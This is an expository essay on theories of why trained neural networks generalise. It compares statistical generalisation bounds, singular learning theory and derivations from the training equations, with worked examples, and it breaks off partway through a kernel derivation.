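# Idealised models versus first-principles derivations in explaining why trained neural networks generalise

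## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets from examples during training. Generalisation is the trained network's success on data not used in training. Without it, a network would be no better than a lookup table. Networks generalise well on images, speech, text and much else, but nobody has a complete theory of why. Classical learning theory gives reasons to expect poor generalisation when a learner has many more adjustable constants than training examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, yet making them even larger tends to improve their performance on new data.

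### A network with two weights

Suppose a computer has to learn what fruit costs. Each example is a basket of x₁ apples and x₂ pears, together with the price y of the whole basket. The network is the function

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

so its two weights amount to guesses at the price of an apple and the price of a pear. A network of practical size contains a great many such weighted sums, arranged in layers, and a simple nonlinear function acts on the output of one layer before it enters the next. The number of sums (neurons) in a layer is the layer's width. The vocabulary is the same at either size.

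The training set is the examples from which the computer sets the weights. Here it holds a single basket, one apple and one pear for 2 euros. The loss is a number that measures the network's error. For a problem like this it is usually the squared error, L = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A constant, the learning rate, scales each step. (Gradient flow is the same process with infinitely small steps.) In the fruit network both components of the gradient equal 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2), so every step changes both weights by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at (0, 0), the first step leads to (0.4, 0.4) and the second to (0.64, 0.64). The weights approach (1, 1), where the loss is zero.

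The test set consists of baskets that the computer did not use in training. Suppose apples and pears really cost 1 euro each, and the test basket holds three apples and a pear. The weights (1, 1) give the correct price of 4 euros. The weights (2.5, −0.5) fit the training basket just as well, but they give a price of 7 euros for the test basket. Their training error is 0 and their test error, again squared, is 9. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits the training set. The network is overparameterised, which means that it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data exactly.

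Gradient descent arrived at (1, 1) because each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. Starting from (0, 0), the difference stays at zero, and (1, 1) is the only fitting pair with equal weights. Starting from (3, 0), the same rule would have ended at (2.5, −0.5). The training rule and the starting point together favour some of the fitting functions over others, and this kind of preference is called inductive bias.

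This deduction is complete and exact, but it does not show that the network generalises. If an apple cost 1.80 and a pear 0.20, the training basket would still cost 2, training would still end at (1, 1), and the network would price the test basket at 4 instead of 5.60. Success on the test basket therefore depends on the actual prices of the fruit, which we cannot learn by studying gradient descent.

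### How many of the fitting solutions are bad?

Enormous numbers of different weight settings can fit the training set of a network with thousands or billions of weights. Some of these settings generalise and others do not, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) calls it a mystery that gradient descent so often finds ones that do. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so fitting the training set does not guarantee generalisation. It is only partly true that most of the settings that fit would fail on new data, although the puzzle is commonly described as training somehow finding an exception.

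The crudest way to test whether networks can generalise without gradient descent is "guess and check", which means drawing weights at random from a fixed distribution until a draw fits the training data, then measuring its test error. Because the method doesn't use gradient descent, any generalisation must come from the architecture, the weight distribution and the data. It is too slow to be practical beyond a few dozen training examples.

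Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a counting method from statistical physics. They gave every weight one of two values, +1 or −1, so that their smallest network, with 75,958 weights, could take 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ different forms. The algorithm wanders among these forms by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it visits some combination of training accuracy and test accuracy, it makes that combination less attractive for the future. Once the visits have evened out, the accumulated penalties give an estimate of how many networks have each combination, and from that one can read the test accuracy of a typical network among those that fit. The longest run took 645 hours. These are the results for the smallest network, as percentages of correct answers on 10,000 test images, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST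 (items of clothing):

| Training images | MNIST, typical fitting network | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical fitting network | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Blind guessing among ten classes would score 10%. With 30 training images, the strong version of the puzzle is about right, because a typical fitting network does badly and gradient descent finds one that is roughly twice as good. With 600 images, a typical fitting network does tolerably well and gradient descent improves on it by 9 to 14 points. The advantage does not shrink with every increase in training images. For a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues used small networks with two-valued weights to make the counting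 feasible, whereas networks in ordinary practice have continuous weights.

Architecture also matters. Alexander and colleagues proved two theorems about matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements of it. Guess and check gets worse as the matrices grow wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data, but it improves as the number of matrices grows, until it is perfect. The theorem on width covers several activation functions, while the theorem on depth assumes normalised Gaussian weights and no activation function. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

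*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately produced solutions that generalise extremely poorly, by training networks on data sets poisoned with wrong labels. These solutions occupied much smaller regions of weight space than ordinary solutions do. Small differences in width produce large differences in volume, since a region twice as wide along each of N weights has 2ᴺ times the volume. It is therefore plausible that training misses the bad solutions partly because they occupy so little volume, though the experiments do not prove it.

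So the puzzle remains, in a more careful form. Many weight settings fit the training data, but some of them would do badly on new data, and their share depends on the architecture and the amount of training data. Gradient descent usually finds a setting that does well on new data, often better than the typical fit.

### A science that starts with its equations

In most sciences the underlying rule is the thing to discover. Here the engineers wrote it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what it takes to specify a training run:

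- the architecture, a function f(x; θ) of an input x and the weights θ;
- the data, a list of inputs paired with the right outputs;
- the task, a loss ℒ(θ) to minimise;
- the learning rule, for instance θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η∇ℒ(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) with learning rate η, together with a recipe for the random starting weights.

An experimenter can also record every weight, gradient and intermediate value at every step, and can rerun the training with one detail changed. A chemist can't do this with the molecules in a flask. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is "complexity" and not "opacity". The fruit network had one conserved quantity, which determined the outcome. In a network with nonlinear layers, the step for each weight depends on the current values of the other weights, and there may be hundreds of billions of them.

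It is fair to say that the equations for how the weights move are fully known, but less fair to say this of everything that determines test error. Test error is an average over the distribution that the training examples come from. The examples themselves are a known list, but Simon and colleagues describe them as samples from an *unknown* distribution and add that real data have so far defied simple characterisation.

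Because the rule is fully known, anyone who wants the test error of a particular network can train it and measure the error. This simulation is exact, but it explains almost nothing because it is as complicated as the thing it reproduces. A theory therefore has to leave out some of the detail.

### Derivation, approximation, idealisation

In a first-principles derivation, a theorist deduces a result from the definitions of the network, the data and the training rule, and states every approximation. The argument about w₁ − w₂ is a small example. For networks of practical size, theorists usually can't complete the deduction without simplifying the problem.

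The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas through a constant R. Real gases at low density obey it closely but not perfectly. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, in this case the real gas. An idealisation is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. Norton's *Infinite Idealizations* (2012) applies this distinction to the ideal gas law. A gas of very many particles that do not interact with one another would obey the law exactly. No such gas exists, but this imaginary gas is the idealisation. The equation itself is an approximation when it is used to describe a real gas, such as the air in a room.

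An idealisation can always be demoted to an approximation by dropping the imaginary gas and keeping the formula. Promoting an approximation to an idealisation can fail, and the failure is easiest to miss when someone takes a limit to infinity. In Norton's geometrical example, a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the infinitely long body is a cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2. So 2.36 is an excellent approximation for long ellipsoids, but the infinite cylinder is a poor idealisation of them. In other cases there is no limiting body. If a sphere grows evenly in every direction, the ratio tends to zero, but an infinitely large sphere is a contradiction in terms. Theorists of neural networks routinely take widths to infinity, so it is worth asking each time whether they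 are describing an infinite network or only using the limit to get a formula for a large one.

After the idealisation come the corrections. Johannes van der Waals set out in his dissertation to account for the departures from the gas laws at high pressure, and he traced them, as Montelius recounted in his *Award ceremony speech* (1910) for the Nobel Prize, partly to the space that molecules take up and partly to the attraction between them. His equation has a term for each:

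(P + n²a/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

In van der Waals's equation, b represents the size of the molecules and a the strength of their attraction. At low density both terms become negligible and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. A worked example in OpenStax's *9.6 Non-Ideal Gas Behavior*, a textbook chapter, considers 3.46 moles of carbon dioxide in a 4.25-litre flask at 229 °C. The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 33.5 atmospheres, and van der Waals's equation gives 32.4.

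The two corrections have opposite effects. Correcting for molecular size alone raises the pressure to 34.74 atmospheres, and correcting for attraction then lowers it by 2.38. Correcting only for size gives a result further from 32.4 than making no correction at all. A partly corrected model is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the uncorrected one.

The values of a and b, moreover, come from measurements on each gas. The molecular picture supplies the form of the correction and experiment supplies the numbers, which makes the equation something less than a pure deduction. A more systematic scheme is the virial equation, which CSU East Bay's chemistry notes present as a power series in the inverse of the molar volume V_m (the volume of one mole):

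PV_m/RT = 1 + B(T)/V_m + C(T)/V_m² + …

One can add terms in order, and the first of them, B(T), carries most of the information about the forces between molecules.

A result can be both first-principles and idealised, because "first-principles" describes how someone reached it and "idealised" describes the system it is about. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, follows by strict deduction from the properties of a gas that does not exist. A theorem about networks can likewise be rigorous and describe a fictional network, so a reader has to ask which steps the theorist deduced, which they assumed, and which network the conclusion is exactly true of. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a fictional system can *explain* a real one.

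### Three approaches, and three things to explain

Some theorists try to derive generalisation from statistical principles about samples or from the equations of training. Others solve an idealised network exactly, for instance one with infinitely wide layers or with the nonlinear functions removed, and then add corrections. A third group measures trained networks, looks for regularities such as a power law between test loss and network size, and then tries to explain them. These approaches overlap. Simon and colleagues group solvable models, infinite limits and measured regularities under the name "learning mechanics", a theory of the training process, and regard the statistical approach as a separate, complementary perspective. They allow interim assumptions, provided that somebody eventually explains them from first principles.

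These groups can talk past one another, because "explaining generalisation" has at least three meanings.

It can mean showing that generalisation is *possible*, by identifying conditions under which a learner with far more weights than examples can still have low test error. For the fruit network, it is enough to show that the weights (1, 1) fit the training basket and price the other baskets correctly.

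Explaining generalisation can mean showing that it *happens*: that the training procedure people use, on the data they have, leads to weights of the good kind. This requires the argument about w₁ − w₂, the start at (0, 0), and the fact that the two fruits cost the same.

It can also mean predicting *how much* a network generalises, by calculating its test error before anyone measures it. The theory of the fruit network can do this even where the network generalises badly. With apples at 1.80 and pears at 0.20, the theory predicts a squared error of 2.56 on the test basket.

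A proof that something is possible does not need to predict a number, and a correct number for an infinitely wide network does not yet establish what happens in a finite one. Of the demands on an explanation, numerical prediction is the hardest to meet in realistic settings. Test loss falls along smooth power laws as networks and data sets grow, and engineers rely on those curves. But according to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can robustly predict the exponents from the properties of the data and the architecture.

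## The case for deducing generalisation from statistical principles

Statistical learning theory treats the training examples as a random sample and works out how far the error on that sample can differ from the error on new data. Its main result is the generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the test error or on the generalisation gap. Such a bound is attractive because it can hold for the actual trained network, with its actual width and all its nonlinear functions. The proof does not require solving the equations of training or substituting a simpler network, and it holds whether or not gradient descent found the weights. However, a bound can be true but useless. For example, a bound that puts the error rate below 300% is called vacuous, because no error rate exceeds 100%.

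### Counting the possible networks

If somebody fixes the weights of an image classification network before looking at any data, the fraction of n random examples that the network misclassifies behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error rate exceeds this measured rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For 50,000 examples and t = 0.01, this is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

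Training, however, chooses the weights after the data arrive, and chooses them because they do well on these very examples. If enough people toss a coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads, and there is nothing special about that person's coin. To allow for the choice, one requires that the sample mislead about none of the functions that training could have picked. Let H be the set of these functions and |H| their number. The probability that at least one of several mishaps occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that the sample misleads by t or more about any function in H is at most |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives

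gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample for which the inequality fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every function in H at once, so it holds for the one that training selected.

A network with 1 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the limit on the gap is about 15, which makes the bound vacuous by a wide margin.

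Suppose instead that 8,000 bits are enough to describe the trained network, despite its million weights. There are only 2^8,000 descriptions of that length, so ln|H| falls to about 5,545 and the limit on the gap falls to 0.24. This limit holds only if somebody fixed the code, the rule that turns descriptions into networks, before seeing the data. Otherwise one could describe the trained network with the single bit "0" and conclude that its gap is almost zero. With 50,000 examples, the bound drops below 1 once the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), or about a seventh of a bit for each of the million weights.

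A more flexible form of the theorem replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a share that the theorist allots in advance to each function h, and the shares add up to 1. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a short proof. It is the same as the earlier proof, except that each function receives the portion P(h)δ of the permitted risk instead of an equal portion. The larger a function's share, the tighter its bound. The bound holds even if P is not a correct belief about the world, although a bad choice of P makes it loose.

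The proof assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test cases, and that the code or the shares were fixed before the data were seen. It assumes nothing about the network. Any idealisation is in the sampling, and it is a serious one for running text, because each word depends on the words before it.

Theorists often treat weights as real numbers, which makes |H| infinite, so they measure the size of H in other ways. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in H can give every possible labelling. The Rademacher complexity measures how closely the functions in H can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs. Both are properties of the whole set of functions, and both are very high for large networks.

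### Random labels

By 2015 theorists knew that these measures were useless for networks of practical size. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay, says they were cautiously optimistic that somebody would find the sense in which trained networks are simple, and that useful bounds would follow. It mentions two candidates, the size of the weights and the stability of gradient descent when one training example changes.

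Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the result without changing the architecture, the learning rate or anything else. There was nothing to learn, since the labels no longer had any connection with the pictures. These are their results, in per cent, for networks without explicit regularisation (added devices, such as a penalty on large weights, meant to discourage overfitting):

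| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set with true labels. With random labels they did nearly as well on the training set but no better than guessing on the test set. Training on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long, according to the retrospective. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. The networks still fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels or replaced the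 pictures with noise.

Two runs of the small Inception network show why the older bounds cannot explain its generalisation. The gap is 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, although the architecture, number of weights, images and training rule are the same. A bound computed from these alone has the same value in both runs. It must be at least 90 points to be valid for the random labels, so it cannot explain the gap of 14. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity for the unrestricted network as explanations. It also rules out uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much the learned function changes when one training example changes, because that measure ignores the labels too. Hardt and Recht, two of Zhang's co-authors, had published a stability bound the year before.

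Regularisation helped only a little and does not appear to be what keeps the networks simple. Adding random cropping and weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the large network on ImageNet could still memorise most of its random labels with regularisers switched on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains how this undermines the classical argument from simplicity. If the effective class of functions were simple, the gap between training and test error would have to be small even for random labels, and the failure to learn would show up as high training error, but it shows up as high test error instead.

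The experiment does not rule out bounds whose value depends on the labels or on the particular network that training returned, such as the description-length bound. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten classes must encode those labels, which takes about 166,000 bits. The bound becomes vacuous at 144,000 bits, so it correctly gives no guarantee for such a network.

### Uniform convergence and a classifier that defeats it

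The union-bound argument is an example of uniform convergence, which means that, for a typical sample, training error is close to test error for all the functions in a class at once. After 2016, many theorists tried to save the method by shrinking the class. They argued that gradient descent picks only a few of the functions a network can represent, perhaps those whose weights stay near their starting values, so the bound need only hold for those.

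Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how generalisation bounds change with the amount of training data. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. Two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting point as the training set grew. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error by about 70% and multiply the bounds by more than six. The bounds behaved better when each training step used more examples, but a theory of generalisation is flawed if its bounds can grow with more data while the test error falls.

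They then constructed a case in which the method fails no matter how one shrinks the class of classifiers. Each input has a short signal part and a long noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D coordinates, with D much larger than n, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise vector is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, with learning rate 1, for each training example. Its weights on the signal end up as 2nu, and its weights on the noise as the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its y.

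One can work out how this classifier scores an example, counting a positive score as a correct answer:

- On a new example the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes almost nothing, because independent random vectors in a space of very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The answer is correct.
- On a training example the signal contributes 4 and the noise about 32, since the example's own noise vector is part of the weights. The answer is again correct.
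- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

The classifier generalises almost perfectly, yet it misclassifies every example in a "bad" data set S′, which is the training set S with its noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely to be drawn as S. Uniform convergence allows a theorist to exclude a small fraction δ of unrepresentative samples, but the same samples must be excluded for every classifier. Every sample is the bad one for some classifier, so the theorist cannot exclude all the bad samples. Some classifier with a test error below ε will therefore have an error of 1 on a sample that remains, which makes the bound at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces and that generalise well.

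The same thing can happen in a neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained one with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radii 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They made the bad data set by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. The network misclassified every point in it, while its error on ordinary test data fell as the training set grew. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on the large scale but crinkled on the small scale. The crinkles lie around the training points, where test data rarely fall, so they prevent uniform convergence without harming generalisation.

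The theorem covers bounds that work in both directions, limiting both how far test error can rise above training error and how far it can fall below it. A purely one-sided method would escape the theorem, though Nagarajan and Kolter knew of none and showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction, also become nearly vacuous in their settings. Training with explicit regularisation could give different results, and proofs by other means, such as weaker notions of stability, could also escape. The theorem applies to particular constructions, and only the conjecture extends it to the networks people use.

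A particular algorithm can generalise on a particular distribution even when uniform convergence cannot explain why. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this is consistent with an older result that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability, because learnability is a property of a whole learning problem, not of one algorithm on one distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter's construction also rules out a good description-length bound, at least for the original classifier. Their result covers bounds that assign a separate value to each function, and the description-length bound does this and holds in both directions if one halves δ. Intuitively, no short message describes the noise weights because they are D random numbers. Setting them to zero produces a different classifier, which is easy to describe and has a good bound.

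### Bounds for the network that training found

Something like that exchange, in which one proves a bound for a close relative of the trained network, occurs in most of the successful bounds. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, gave what they believed to be the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They used PAC-Bayes theory, in which one bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution Q. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The theorist chooses another distribution, P, before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

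kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Here ê is the average training error of networks from Q, and e is their average test error. KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far Q departs from P, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and kl is the same measure applied to two error rates. The formula gives an upper bound on e from ê and KL(Q ‖ P). This bound is lower for solutions in a broad region of equally good weights, because Q can then be broad too, and a broad Q takes fewer bits to specify than an exact setting of every weight.

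Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They trained a network by gradient descent and centred P on its random starting weights, which do not depend on the data. Then they ran a second optimisation, starting from the trained weights, to find the Q that gave the lowest bound.

| Labels | Hidden layers | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomised network | Bound |
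| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | one of 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| True | two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| Random | one of 600 | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

For the smaller network with true labels, KL(Q ‖ P) was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. That is a short description of 471,000 weights, and close to the 8,000 bits of the earlier example. With random labels, KL(Q ‖ P) was 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous. The method therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the older measures failed to do.

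These bounds apply to the randomised network, which draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction, not to the single network that training produced. They are also loose. The test error measured on images held back from training is about 3%, while the best bound is 16%. Anyone who only wanted a guarantee would use the held-back images. A bound helps explain generalisation only if it identifies something about the network that makes it generalise, here the breadth of the region around the solution. Dziugaite and Roy say they have not explained why gradient descent ends up in such regions, and they leave that hard problem to future work.

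Wilson makes the boldest case for the statistical approach. He argues that understanding deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation, because the bound with ln(1/P(h)) has been available for decades and covers the cases considered mysterious. He recommends giving each network a prior probability P(h) that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Nobody can compute that length, but the size of the network's compressed file is an upper limit on it, apart from small constants. One can therefore evaluate the bound for a network trained by any method, using its training error and compressed file size. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a model with millions of weights.

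Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each power of x. The penalty makes the polynomial use high powers only where low ones don't fit the data. The polynomial gives a sensible curve for simple data and can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model favours simple solutions without ruling out others. He also reproduces the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, and extends the account to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. The examples show that a model capable of memorising noise can still generalise on structured data, and that this is not peculiar to neural networks. However, Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for simplicity into the loss, so the source of that preference in a neural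 network still needs explaining.

Wilson argues mainly that as networks get larger, the weight settings that generalise take up a growing share of the volume of settings that fit, so almost any training method will find one. He supports this with published experiments in which guess and check did about as well as gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues' counts, in which gradient descent beat the typical fitting network, are less favourable to him, as is Alexander and colleagues' theorem that guess and check gets worse with width. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. His bound shows that a compressible network with low training error generalises, but researchers have only observed, not deduced, that training produces compressible networks on natural data.

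The method is harder to apply to language models because their loss has no upper limit, their tokens (words or parts of words) are not independent, and the models are huge. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with nearly a billion weights, but they had to count whole documents as examples and compress the models so severely that they produced poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted tokens instead, using martingales, a tool for sequences in which each term may depend on the earlier ones. A training set has vastly more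 tokens than documents, so milder compression was enough, and they could obtain bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model that people use in practice. Their approach also removes the most doubtful idealisation of the original argument, that the examples are independent.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the martingale bound. For a model with N weights stored in b bits each, trained on D tokens from a vocabulary of V, the complexity per token is C ≈ (N/D) b ln 2. The limit on the gap is then

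C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss from rounding the weights to b bits),

where Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. They work through a typical case with one weight for every 20 tokens, b = 3 and V = 50,000. C is then about 1/9, and the four terms add up to some 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound allows a test loss of up to 3.8, against about 11 for blind guessing. In other words, the model is guaranteed to be roughly as good as someone choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, where its training loss corresponds to 7.

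The bound also becomes tighter as models grow, because Σ and the rounding loss shrink. The ratio N/D stays fixed if one divides a computing budget optimally between weights and data. But the shrinking is an empirical trend, measured in the Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion weights, so the "provably" in the title depends on more than proof. The guarantee covers only fresh draws of the next token in contexts taken from the training text, and it applies only to the rounded and smoothed model. A model with one weight per 20 tokens also isn't overparameterised in the sense that made the image networks puzzling, although it has hundreds of times more weights than documents.

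Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that bounds on modified networks succeed because the modification removes the small-scale crinkles. If they are right, these results explain the large-scale part of what a network has learned, but a full explanation must also show that the small-scale part is harmless. Wilson answers the objection that the compression is unrealistic by arguing that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the later bounds for language models do not need such drastic compression. This is a fair answer for practical purposes, but it doesn't prove that the small-scale part is harmless.

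### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a second deduction from statistical principles, singular learning theory, which estimates the test loss instead of bounding it. The theory assumes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights. After n examples, the learner multiplies each prior probability by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss on the data. It then averages the predictions of all settings, weighting each in proportion to this product.

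The central quantity is the free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of the total probability left after this multiplication. Let L₀ be the lowest achievable loss. Settings whose loss exceeds L₀ by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so what matters is the volume of settings within about 1/n of the minimum. Suppose that the volume of settings within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. With ε = 1/n the volume is proportional to n^(−λ), the total is roughly e^(−nL₀) n^(−λ), and

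F ≈ nL₀ + λ ln n.

The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, measures complexity. In the fruit network, if every basket holds equal numbers of apples and pears, the loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip with width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. If the proportions of apples and pears vary between baskets, only the true prices give zero loss. The settings within ε of the minimum then form a small oval with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks are singular models, in which many settings of the weights produce the same function, and λ can be far smaller than d/2.

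The expected loss on the next example, which measures generalisation, equals the rise in F when n goes up by one, or about L₀ + λ/n. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the excess loss would be 10 nats if λ were d/2, but 0.01 if λ were 500. The free energy also acts as a kind of Occam's razor. Suppose one region of weights has a loss of 0.10 with λ = 50 and another has a loss of 0.11 with λ = 10. The Bayesian learner favours the second, simpler region until it has seen about 43,000 examples, and the first, more accurate one after that.

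Both premises, Bayesian learning and large n, are open to dispute, and commenters debated them under the 2026 essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. One commenter objected that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling, and that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions but not that those solutions are good. A defender of the theory largely agreed, saying that it explains how very large models *can* generalise but not why trained ones do. The defender expects Bayesian comparisons between regions of weight space to govern much of what gradient descent does, but regards showing this as work still to do.

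In Pakman and colleagues' counts, gradient descent generalised better than random draws from all the networks that fit the training set. A Bayesian learner would produce such a draw if it began with equal probabilities for every network and ruled out those that didn't fit. The Bayesian picture explains a good part of how these small networks generalise, but gradient descent did better than the draws, so it doesn't explain all of it.

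The dispute over n is about the terms the expansion leaves out. Another commenter pointed out that letting n grow while the network stays fixed is the opposite of overparameterisation. The defender replied that physicists and statisticians often use such expansions successfully at moderate n, and that experiments are needed to find out where they hold. But ln n grows so slowly that it is only 10.8 at n = 50,000, where an omitted constant eleven times the size of λ would outweigh the λ ln n term that is supposed to dominate. The critic guesses that networks, especially very wide ones, begin to generalise well before that term takes over, though neither side claimed to have settled the dispute.

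Researchers estimate λ in trained networks by adding noise to gradient descent, so that the weights move randomly around the solution, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In the simplest version, the estimate is n times the average rise, which gives the correct value of ½ for the strip in the fruit network. The true λ is generally unknown for large networks, and the critic doubts that the estimates are close to it. Even an accurate estimate would describe only the neighbourhood of a solution that gradient descent had already reached. Explaining why it reached that solution requires following how the weights change during training.

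## The case for deriving behaviour from the training equations

The most direct way to explain what gradient descent finds is to start from the network and its update rule and calculate the result. Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for their proposed theory. The first is that it be *fundamental*, meaning that it is derived logically from a first-principles description of training and eventually accounts for its own interim assumptions. It should also be mathematical, make predictions that simple, repeatable experiments can test, and cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. Finally, it should be intuitive and useful to engineers, and its proponents should acknowledge where it breaks down.

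*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), a textbook based on research with Boris Hanin, compares deriving a network's behaviour from its training equations to statistical mechanics. Engineers and physicists first found the laws of steam by measurement, and Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs later derived them from the motion of molecules. The microscopic rules of neural networks are known from the start, but theorists still have to work out why a trained network computes one function rather than another.

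### An exact equation for the outputs

The first step of the deduction requires no approximation beyond gradient flow. Suppose there are m training examples, and let fⱼ be the network's output on example j and yⱼ the correct answer. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, L = ½ Σⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ)², where the ½ cancels a factor of 2 later. Let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which the output on input x changes with each weight.

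Under gradient flow the weights θ move against the gradient of the loss:

dθ/dt = −Σⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ).

When the weights move, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, by the chain rule. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(fⱼ − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

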